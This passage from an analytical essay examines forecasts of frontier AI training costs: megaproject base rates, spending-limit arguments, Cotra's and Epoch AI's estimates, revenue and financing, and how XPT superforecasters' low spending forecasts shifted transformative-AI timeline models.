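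Private spending has since overtaken the budget in this scenario. The five companies that Van Nieuwerburgh tracks spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and he gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, over three times the larger of Berg and Ho's annual figures. A government would now add more by pooling many companies' chips for one run than by spending money. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would make the largest run four to five times as big. The cost of the largest run could therefore jump without any rise in national spending on AI.

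Their estimate has several weak points. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, may be the event most likely to prompt a national project, but it would also cut off the chip supply. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before each large increase in scale, which Berg and Ho think may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

### The projects that nobody funded

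We can't estimate the probability of a national AI project from examples like the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone, because lists of megaprojects leave out the proposals that governments refused to fund. The base rate depends on how many serious proposals there were: two funded projects would be a high rate out of five proposals but a very low one out of five hundred.

Energy policy provides some of the missing cases. In 1977 President Carter called the effort to solve the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of Apollo's peak share. In June 2009 the House of Representatives rejected a proposal for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" by 256 votes to 172. Stine points out that the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas energy technology has to sell on the open market.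 AI does too, which is a reason to take the refusals seriously.

Another possible denominator is the number of technologies that matter greatly to a country's defence. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* lists electricity, explosives, steel, computing and the internet, and says that none of them had a Manhattan Project. Governments paid for much of the early work on computing and the internet, but on a far smaller scale. Counting technologies makes large state projects look rare, but it is hard to decide which technologies to include, since one could add radar, jet engines, satellites and dozens more.

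A count of public proposals would miss the Manhattan Project. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, the project was secret and nobody publicly called for it. It grew out of private lobbying, including the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. A future government could also start a secret AI project that would not appear in any public record of proposals.

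Nobody seems to have counted the refused proposals for national technology projects. The largest collection of data on megaprojects, assembled by Bent Flyvbjerg, covers the outcomes of 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Fewer than one in ten finished on budget and on schedule, according to *Ahead by a Century*. That is a useful base rate for overruns in projects that have begun, but it doesn't show how many never began.

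British railways are an exception, because each new line needed an Act of Parliament, which left a record even of plans that came to nothing. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of railway, and companies never built about a third of it. A historian could also count the schemes that failed to get an Act. These records give a denominator for railway lines but not for investment booms, because they leave out technologies that never attracted enough money for a boom.

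Counting projects per year does not require a list of proposals. If the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the only federal technology projects since 1940 to have reached 0.4% of GDP, the United States has started two in 86 years. At that rate, the chance of a new one in any five-year period is about 11%. This estimate rests on only two cases, and both came from a war or a military rivalry, so the chance is probably lower in calm years and higher in a crisis. The 11% also covers projects in any technology, not just AI.

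## Arguments that spending must stop growing

Training costs cannot grow 2.4x a year forever. Starting from the 2025 record of $500 million, a single run would cost more than annual US GDP by about 2038. This limit gives the latest date by which growth must slow. Growth may slow long before then, and the limit doesn't show how likely that is.

A forecaster can use a spending limit to rule out the highest outcomes in a forecast based on past growth. In the random-walk forecast that used the record's own yearly changes, about a fifth of the probability for 2030 lies above 1% of US GDP, or roughly $350 billion. Someone who thinks no developer will pay more than that would move this probability to the limit or below. The 76% chance of at least a tenfold rise would stay the same, because a tenfold rise takes the cost to only $5 billion.

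The general argument is that spending grows faster than its source of funds, and no source is unlimited. Spending growth must therefore slow by the date on which it would exhaust the source:

years left = log₁₀(source ÷ cost) ÷ (OOM per year of cost − OOM per year of source)

The table applies this to the record set in July 2025, with the $20 billion and $100 billion limits held fixed and the US economy growing 3% a year.

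| Most that anyone will pay for one run | Date reached at 2.4x a year | Date reached at 3.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| $100 billion | Mid-2031 | Late 2029 |
| 1% of US GDP | Early 2033 | Late 2030 |
| All of US GDP | 2038 | 2034 |

Raising the limit a hundredfold, from 1% of GDP to all of it, delays the date when spending reaches it by only four to five years. Limit arguments therefore work well against very fast trends, where even a large error in the limit barely changes the date, but are much weaker against slow ones. They also fail if the source of funding grows as fast as the cost, because the formula then gives no date, or if developers find a larger source when the old one runs out.

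### Early deadlines for the 2018 trend

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford the trend that OpenAI had just reported. The computation used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest runs would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and its preliminary experiments.

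Carey set a limit of $20 billion for companies, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The limit for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, with the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents. Under these limits, companies could follow the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. A thousandfold fall in the price of computing, beyond the usual improvement, would add three or four years.

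Carey's calculation has a small mistake. A tenfold rise in computation takes 0.97 years, which is a rate of 1.03 tenfold rises per year, but the calculation uses 0.97 as the rate. Correcting this brings the deadlines forward by three to six months.

The trend ended, but not because developers ran out of money. The record training run of 2021 cost $4 million according to Epoch AI's current list, one five-thousandth of Carey's limit for companies. Carey had described the dates as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner. The dates were correct as upper bounds but would have been poor forecasts of when growth would slow.

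Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in 2022 with Google's cloud prices. If OpenAI's trend continued, a single run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and as much as the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, a run would cost as much as GDP by May 2027. They overstated Apollo's annual cost, putting it at 2.2% of GDP, more than five times its peak share in the budget records. Correcting this error shifts the date at which a run would cost as much as Apollo by only about eight months.

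Lohn and Musser calculated a similar deadline from chip supply. By the end of 2025, they found, the trend would require using every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They assumed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, which they said was probably too many. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia sold at most 1.7 million A100s in 2021 and 2022 combined. Using that lower supply would have brought the deadline forward by about a year and a half.

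Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already had. They were right, since GPT-4 used roughly one-eightieth of the computation that the trend implied for its release date. Their separate estimate for GPT-4, based on a formula for efficient training, was about twice the computation OpenAI used.

They were less successful in predicting what would follow, expecting progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on larger runs. They advised US policymakers to focus on attracting talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Over the next four years, the record cost of a training run rose 125-fold.

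An argument that growth must slow can easily be mistaken for an argument that it must stop. Hadshar quotes an XPT team that cited Carey's analysis as a reason to expect lower spending, because the trend would reach $200 billion in 2023–24, more than even the biggest companies could afford. But Carey had shown only that computation could not keep doubling every 3.5 months. The record training run of 2022 cost about $5 million, so spending could still rise 4,000-fold before reaching Carey's limit for companies. At 2.4x a year, that would take more than nine years.

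### Cotra's estimate of what companies would pay

Cotra used the wealth of technology companies to estimate both how spending would grow and where it would stop. Her argument, which Hadshar quotes, starts with a forecast that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. She thought it quite likely that one run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and another at least $80 million by the end of 2021. If the cost then kept doubling every six months, it would reach $1 billion in late 2023, so her forecast allowed for some slowing.

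Cotra then estimated what a company would pay for a chance to build transformative AI. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow faster than the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by 2040.

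Cotra estimates that only a tenth to a half of a project's budget would go to the final training run. Her figure of $100 billion for the final run in 2040 would require a project budget of between $200 billion and $1 trillion. With a budget of $300 billion, the final run would cost between $30 billion and $150 billion. The low end is more likely, judging by OpenAI's accounts for 2024, when final runs took about a tenth of its computing budget for research and development.

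Spending that rises from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 doubles 6.64 times in 15 years, or about once every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years. Hadshar's comparison with the XPT lists 2.5 years, the value in Cotra's model for the start of the period. Hadshar reports that Cotra agreed it made sense to use this value from 2025 onwards.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Cost in 2040, starting from $1 billion in 2025 |
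|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41x | $181 billion |
| 2.26 years | 1.36x | $100 billion |
| 2.5 years | 1.32x | $64 billion |

The last step is Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. If a training run cost $100 billion in 2040 and spending per run kept growing 1.36x a year, it would reach the ceiling around 2045. In her model, spending growth slows gradually as it approaches the ceiling and then matches GDP growth.

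Much of Cotra's forecast depends on the choice of 2040. Her figures show that a company could afford a $100 billion run by then, but not that reaching that level would take 15 years. She thought the largest companies could already spend tens of billions fairly quickly on a lucrative enough project. If one of them were willing to pay $100 billion by 2032, the same argument would give growth of 1.9x a year. But she also assumed that companies would see a clear opportunity to build transformative AI. Without one, they might spend much less than they could afford.

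### Power, chips and time

A training run also needs electricity, chips and data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of these would allow by 2030. It also considered latency, the delay while chips exchange results. Latency matters because a chip often can't start one step of the calculation until other chips have finished the previous one.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 |
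|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that growth of 4x a year would lead to, would probably be feasible. It expected power to be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. More efficient chips would cut the power needed per FLOP by a factor of four, and less precise arithmetic would cut it by a further factor of two. Running three times as long would reduce the power needed to a third. With all three changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

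Limits on power and chips restrict computation, but spending can keep growing after computation slows. When chips are scarce, developers may pay more for each one, as Anthropic has done with its short-term contracts. They can also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that a large expansion would take three to five years.

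Another limit is the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, a frontier run was using about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity while it ran. Computation for the largest runs was growing 4x to 5x a year and installed capacity 2.3x, so the share needed for one run would roughly double each year. The 2024 study assumed that one run could use at most about a quarter of AI data-centre power. If the same ceiling applied to chips, runs would reach it in three to four years, around 2028 or 2029. Longer runs would postpone this, because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips for the same computation.

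But there is also a limit to how long a run should last. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date. Starting *d* years earlier allows more computing time, but the developer must begin with older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate *r*, the useful computation is proportional to

*d* × e^(−*rd*)

which is highest when *d* = 1/*r*. For chips that improve 1.3x a year and algorithms that halve the computation needed every nine months, *r* is about 1.19 and the best length is ten months. If the training budget also grows 2.4x a year, waiting becomes more valuable and the best length falls to about six months.

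This limit on the length of runs directly affects amortized cost. Since 2018, the number of chips has grown 1.69x a year and the length of runs 1.53x a year. At constant chip prices, these trends together raise amortized cost 2.6x a year. If runs stopped getting longer and the number of chips kept growing at the same rate, cost would grow 1.7x a year. Epoch AI expects that an end to longer runs could slow the growth of computation after 2027, although developers could respond by adding chips faster.

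*AI in 2030* found no compelling reason for current trends to stop before 2030. It projected that the largest models would then require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, with a training cluster costing about $200 billion to buy. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used, a 100-day run would use up about $18 billion of the cluster's value. The purchase price is close to 1% of US GDP at the time of the projection, so it would reach Cotra's ceiling around 2030. The amortized cost of a run would reach it much later.

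### Whether revenue can keep raising the limit

Capital spending at the five companies that build most of the large data centres is now growing faster than the cash that funds it. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI analysis in which this spending grows about 70% a year, while the companies' operating cash flow, the cash from their businesses before investment, grows about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cash after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

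After that point, companies need savings or outside money to keep spending at the same pace. If both trends continued, those sources would have to cover 28% of capital spending after one year and 48% after two. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

AI developers also rely on outside financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips, and Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. That seems right,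 but most of the chip debt relies on Broadcom's guarantee, so the deal is weaker evidence of what lenders would provide to an AI developer alone.

Lenders and shareholders ultimately expect revenue to repay them, so revenue limits how much companies can spend on training. But revenue has grown faster than training costs. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion in all of 2025 and more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). As long as revenue keeps outgrowing training costs, the gap between training spending and this limit will widen each year.

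Revenue growth has limits too. Epoch AI calculated that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, but did not consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy. Because of the second possibility, some forecasters doubt that any fixed share of today's GDP is a real ceiling on spending. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could justify spending trillions on AI that could do much of those workers' work.

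Revenue may not keep pace with spending. Epoch AI suggests that coding agents may have caused a temporary jump in revenue growth in 2026, much as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, compared with 3x the next year. Serving more customers also uses up much of the extra revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that developers often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much demand there will be. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue, while Anthropic made its first profit.

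The table shows what could happen if revenue growth slowed from 3x a year to 2x, 1.5x and finally 1.25x. It starts from Anthropic's reported annualized revenue of $65 billion in July 2026 and the record training cost of $500 million in 2025. It assumes that a developer will spend at most 10% of revenue on one training run.

| Mid-year | Revenue | 10% of revenue | Largest run at 2.4x a year | Largest run at 3.5x a year |
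|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $65 billion | $6.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2027 | $195 billion | $20 billion | $2.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 2028 | $390 billion | $39 billion | $6.9 billion | $21 billion |
| 2029 | $585 billion | $59 billion | $17 billion | $75 billion |
| 2030 | $731 billion | $73 billion | $40 billion | $263 billion |
| 2031 | $914 billion | $91 billion | $96 billion | $919 billion |

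Training costs would reach the limit in early 2029 if they grow 3.5x a year, and in mid-2031 if they grow 2.4x a year. Raising the limit to 20% of revenue would delay this by only about eight months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. Lenders and shareholders are paying for computing capacity now because they expect revenue to keep rising, so a fall in expected revenue could slow spending much sooner.

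## How forecasters read the same record in 2022

By mid-2022 a forecaster could read the record of training costs either as a lasting plateau or as a pause in fast growth. Participants in the XPT had to choose between these readings to answer the tournament's Question 46, which asked how much would be spent on computing in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The teams also had to write down their reasons.

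The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields related to existential risk. Most participants skipped the questions about AI spending, hardware prices and algorithms. According to Hadshar, 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question, and only five or six of those experts specialised in AI.

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts, and let them revise their answers after discussion, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

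### The forecasts

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) gives the two groups' forecasts for 2030 as about $100 million to $180 million, with the superforecasters at the bottom of that range.

| Superforecasters | End of 2024 | End of 2030 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $35 million | $100 million | about $300 million |
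| 95th percentile | $70 million | $250 million | about $1 billion |

Each participant gave a 95th percentile, a cost that they thought the largest experiment had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and the second row shows the median of those answers. The 2030 figures come from a comment on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. The 2050 figures follow from the doubling times that Hadshar calculated between 2024 and 2050, which were 8.4 years for the median and 6.7 years for the 95th percentile. For the median:

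$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) = $35 million × 8.5 ≈ $300 million

According to Lukas Finnveden's comment on Cotra and Piper's post, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on the tournament's main subject.

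Another commenter on Cotra and Piper's post suspected groupthink among the superforecasters. The scoring of long-run questions may have encouraged it. The organisers couldn't wait until 2050 to reward the best answers, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Someone who expected a $10 billion training run by 2050, but expected everyone else to disagree, had little reason to submit that number. On the related question of when advanced AI will arrive, Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. But forecasts also converge when people learn from each other, so this doesn't show that the superforecasters were merely conforming.

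### One doubling time, many possible paths

A doubling time of 8.4 years is an average of 8.6% growth a year. Hadshar calculated it from the first and last dates only, so it leaves out any change in the growth rate between them. The 2030 median shows that the superforecasters expected growth to slow.

| Period | Median cost | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 1.19x | 4.0 years |
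| 2030–2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 1.06x | 12.6 years |
| 2024–2050 | $35 million to $300 million | 1.086x | 8.4 years |

At a steady 8.6% a year, the cost in 2030 would be only $57 million. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* mistakenly assumed steady growth for the 95th percentile, extrapolating from the doubling time to about $140 million in 2032. He corrected himself after learning that the actual forecast for 2030 was $250 million.

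Different paths can have the same end points. If spending grew 1.76x a year from $35 million, it would reach $300 million in late 2028. If it then stayed flat until 2050, the doubling time calculated from the end points would still be 8.4 years. A forecaster who expected one more burst of growth and then a long plateau would have a different view of AI from one who expected slow growth throughout.

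The difference matters more when someone extends the rate beyond 2050, as Cotra's model requires. The 8.4-year doubling time gives about $8 billion in 2090, and the 12.6-year doubling time gives about $3 billion.

The superforecasters also seem to have been too confident about the distant future. Their 95th percentile was twice the median for 2024 and about 3.4 times the median for 2050, although the 2050 forecast looked about 13 times as far ahead. In a random walk, uncertainty on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of time, which here means 3.6-fold. If the 95th percentile was twice the median for 2024, it should therefore have been about 12 times the median for 2050. That would be $3.6 billion instead of $1 billion, before allowing for any uncertainty about the average growth rate.

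### A multiplier or a destination

One team said its lower forecasts, including its median, were a modest multiple of what projects cost at the time. Its higher forecasts followed Cotra's view that spending would rise quickly towards some larger amount, such as what a technology company could afford or a megaproject's share of GDP.

Neither method starts from a growth rate. In the first, the forecaster chooses a multiple of today's cost. Another team said that training costs had stayed at around $10 million, and relative to that cost the medians correspond to multipliers of 3.5 for 2024, 10 for 2030 and 30 for 2050. Multiplying by 3.5 in just over two years requires growth of nearly 1.8x a year, while multiplying by 30 in 28 years requires only 1.13x. The forecaster has predicted a severe slowdown, perhaps without noticing, since each multiplier may seem reasonable by itself and 30 times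 today's cost sounds large.

In the second method, the forecaster chooses a future spending level and a date, and the growth rate follows from them. Cotra's $100 billion in 2040 is an example. The method makes large increases easy to imagine, because corporate and megaproject budgets were thousands of times larger than the cost of any training run. Its weakness is the date, since a company's wealth doesn't show when the company would spend it.

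Forecasters could also extend the trend in computation and adjust for falling prices, which was a third method. Early in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published two such trends, with computation doubling every 9.9 months for large-scale models and every 5.6 months for notable models in general. If the price of computation halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra had forecast in 2020, spending would grow about 1.76x a year on the slower trend and 3.3x on the faster one. The table applies these rates starting from a cost of $10 million when the tournament closed.

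| Basis | End of 2024 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower trend (1.76x a year) | $34 million | $1 billion |
| Faster trend (3.3x a year) | $140 million | about $190 billion |
| Superforecasters' median | $35 million | $100 million |

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was a defensible reading of the public record, although it almost exactly matched the slower of the two published growth trends. Their median for 2030, $100 million, was a tenth of what even that trend implied. The faster trend was no guide to 2030, since it implied spending of $190 billion, roughly nine times what Google spent on all its research and development in 2018. A forecaster could reasonably have expected growth to slow after 2024, but a median that low required a strong reason to expect it to slow that much that soon.

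### The reasons for low forecasts

Several teams relied on the recent plateau in spending. One observed that DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, had cost roughly the same, which implies a base rate of zero growth over about five years. But that comparison starts with one of DeepMind's exceptionally expensive game-playing systems. Another team put GPT-3 at $4.6 million. If PaLM cost about $10 million, the highest training cost for a language model had grown about 50% a year since 2020. Growth estimates based on the teams' own figures could therefore range from zero to about 50% a year, depending on the first model chosen.

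The best argument for a plateau was that several predictions of rapid growth had already failed. As far as anyone knew, nobody had spent close to what OpenAI's old trend implied for 2021. This was good evidence against a doubling every few months but weak evidence against a doubling every year or so, because a record that rises in large jumps will often stay flat for two or three years.

A second argument was that language models would run out of text. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size because it was trained on more text with the same amount of computation. One team inferred that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would lack enough data to train well. It expected models to be smaller and therefore to use less computation.

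The second step does not follow from the first. Chinchilla was smaller than its predecessor but took no less computation to train. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and DeepMind found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Ten times as much text would therefore justify a hundred times as much computation. If the limit was 100 billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, developers could efficiently use only about twice Chinchilla's computation. But that limit rested on a claim about how much text existed, which DeepMind's experiments had not measured. Developers were also willing to exceed such a limit, since PaLM had 540 billion parameters. One participant doubted that the shortage would last, because developers could train on other data such as video.

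Corporate cost-cutting was a third reason. Technology shares had fallen sharply, and one team pointed to "belt-tightening" at Meta and Google. This reasoning assumed that training budgets rise and fall with the rest of a company's spending. That would seriously constrain an expense as large as Apollo or a national telecoms network, but Google spent about $20 billion on research and development even in 2018, and a $100 million training run would have taken 0.5% of that. The company could have cut its research budget by a tenth and still increased its largest run tenfold. Cotra considered the same downturn and concluded only that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely.

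Some teams expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models to offset the cost of training larger ones. One team thought costs might fall after 2030. This assumed that developers would keep most of the savings. But for a decade, as computation got cheaper, they had bought so much more of it that training costs kept rising. Savings could eventually outpace the demand for larger models, but the record contained no example of this.

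Another participant suggested that time would limit the cost, because developers seemed to agree that an experiment should last no more than a few months. A 100-day run on 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would cost about $41 million at the rental price estimated for BLOOM. A run of the same length costing $300 million, the superforecasters' median for 2050, would need about 73,000 chips, or around 4% of the most that Nvidia could have sold in 2021 and 2022. The hardware already on the market was therefore enough for a run of that cost, even with a strict limit on time.

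The question also covered models that developers never release. Hadshar says that the forecasters did not highlight this. But the tournament report, as Finnveden quotes it, lists secret experiments among the arguments for lower forecasts, which makes sense only if someone thought that secret runs would not count. Cotra had guessed that the largest unreleased models were already 2 to 8 times as large as the largest published one. Multiplying the superforecasters' $35 million by that range gives $70 million to $280 million, so a misunderstanding of the rules could explain a large part of the gap for 2024, though not the slow growth afterwards.

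### The reasons for high forecasts

The teams that expected higher spending emphasised competition between rich companies. They implicitly assumed that companies in a technology race spend much more than they would alone. But Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already been competing during the plateau, when the record cost barely rose, so competition alone did not guarantee rapid growth in spending.

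Developers had raised the record for training computation about sixfold in the 15 months or so after GPT-3, but most of that growth did not show up in costs because hardware, including Google's own chips, had become cheaper. There was also public evidence of larger budgets. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and a commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* said that about half of it was for computing. If OpenAI had spent that $500 million on one project, and a tenth to a half of it had gone to the final run, as Cotra assumed, that run would have cost $50 million to $250 million. This estimate is high because OpenAI would presumably spread the money over several models, but even a third of it overlaps with the range of forecasts for 2024.

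One team also thought there was a "not small" probability that a government or an international collaboration would fund an AI megaproject, and cited the Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the fusion reactor ITER. The historical frequency supports this view over a long enough period. If American megaprojects continue at the rate of the 82 years before the tournament, when there were two, the chance of another between 2022 and 2050 is about 50%.

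Only some of those projects would be about AI. If one in ten were, the chance of an AI megaproject by 2050 would be about 7%. Such a project could afford a final training run costing more than $10 billion, so the chance of a run above $1 billion by 2050 should be at least 7%, even before counting other causes. The superforecasters' typical 95th percentile for 2050 was about $1 billion, which implies only a 5% chance of a larger run from all causes, including ordinary commercial growth. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and smaller international projects on the scale of the accelerator are more common than national megaprojects. The team that raised the possibility may also have given a higher 95th percentile than most.

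A few participants considered an even larger effect. If AI sped up economic growth, its owners could spend almost any amount on further training, and one forecaster gave astronomical numbers for this reason. No past case provides a base rate for such growth, so estimates of it depend on a theory of what AI will do to the economy. The possibility hardly affects the median forecast if most forecasters think it improbable.

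### What the spending forecasts did to predictions of transformative AI

Spending forecasts affect estimates of when developers could build transformative AI (TAI), because higher spending makes a given amount of computation affordable sooner. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's forecasts into two models to see how much they affected those estimates.

Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation a transformative AI model would need from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. It then estimates when developers could afford that amount. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed and replaced the forecasts for spending, hardware prices and algorithms.

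| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the computation needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' inputs lowered the model's probability that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 from 46% to 20%, and moved its median year for TAI from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar's other summary of the tournament gives a median of about 2080, but the model's probabilities of TAI, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, fit 2090 better. The forecasters' more extreme inputs gave medians from about 2065 to later than 2100.

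Spending growth had the largest effect of any single input. In Cotra's model, spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP, roughly $500 billion, by about 2050. The superforecasters' median for that year is $300 million, about 1,700 times less. Their lower starting cost accounts for a factor of about 30, and slower growth for the remaining factor of nearly 60. The slower fall in hardware prices they expected makes a difference of about 15-fold over 25 years. They also expected faster algorithmic progress, which works in the opposite direction, but they had forecast only how efficiently developers could train an image classifier to a fixed standard. Cotra had assumed slower progress for TAI because it is a broader and less well-defined target.

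The second model was Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in 2023. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a language model's predictions improve with more computation, to estimate the computation needed for TAI. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median year for TAI from 2036 to 2065 and lowered the probability of TAI by 2050 from 70% to 38%. The experts' inputs gave a median of 2052.

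Epoch AI's default assumption was that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11% and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%, so neither overlaps with Epoch AI's. At about 60% a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, spending multiplies by 110 in ten years. At 8.6% a year, which is within both of the other ranges, it multiplies by 2.3. Hadshar found that spending growth again made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra but slower progress than Epoch AI, so their forecasts of it offset their spending forecasts in Cotra's model and reinforced them in Epoch AI's.

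The tournament's ranges for growth are too narrow because they pair low forecasts for 2024 with low forecasts for 2050, and high forecasts with high ones. Someone who expected $35 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2050 would be predicting growth of about 14% a year, which is outside the superforecasters' range but still far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

### Why the model outputs are not the forecasters' views

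The superforecasters thought TAI much less likely than either model implied. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%. With their inputs, Cotra's model gave about 35% and the Direct Approach 53%. The experts' survey answer was 16%, while the Direct Approach with their inputs gave 65%.

Part of the difference comes from definitions. The survey's forecasters estimated the chance of a year in which the world economy grew more than 15%, while Cotra's model concerns whether the computation for a transformative system is affordable. A developer might have enough computation and still lack a good method, or build the system without causing such fast growth. The survey also offered no rewards for accuracy, and its answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100.

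Combining one group's spending forecasts with another group's model raises a deeper problem, because what companies will spend depends on what they expect to get. Cotra estimated how much a company would spend if it saw a chance to build transformative AI (TAI). The superforecasters forecast spending without that assumption, and most of them thought TAI was unlikely for decades. One participant in the discussion under *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* pointed out that forecasters who thought TAI needed less computation would probably predict higher spending too. A model that assumes TAI is within reach but uses spending forecasts from people who doubt this will therefore tend to give dates that are too late.

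A commenter in the same discussion argued that none of these inputs matters as much as the amount of computation TAI requires. He got a median of about 2030 by changing the estimate of that amount and keeping Cotra's other inputs. Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more important and more subjective, but replied that moving the median from 2050 to 2090 is a large change for anyone who accepts Cotra's estimate. Both are right. Developers can soon meet a low requirement with almost any budget, so spending growth matters most when the requirement is thousands or millions of times beyond current training runs.

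Hadshar's best guess was much closer to Cotra's than to the superforecasters'. She chose a doubling time of three years and spending of $650 million for 2025, roughly halfway between Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million and Cotra's main forecast. She thought the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which Cotra had used as comparisons, gave an upper bound on spending rather than a median, because governments might never get involved and few companies might ever be rich enough to spend that much.

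### Slow change and long arguments

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity. Nine superforecasters and two experts were sceptical, and eleven experts were concerned. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The project is the institute's most direct study of why careful forecasters disagree about AI, though the participants were not discussing training budgets.

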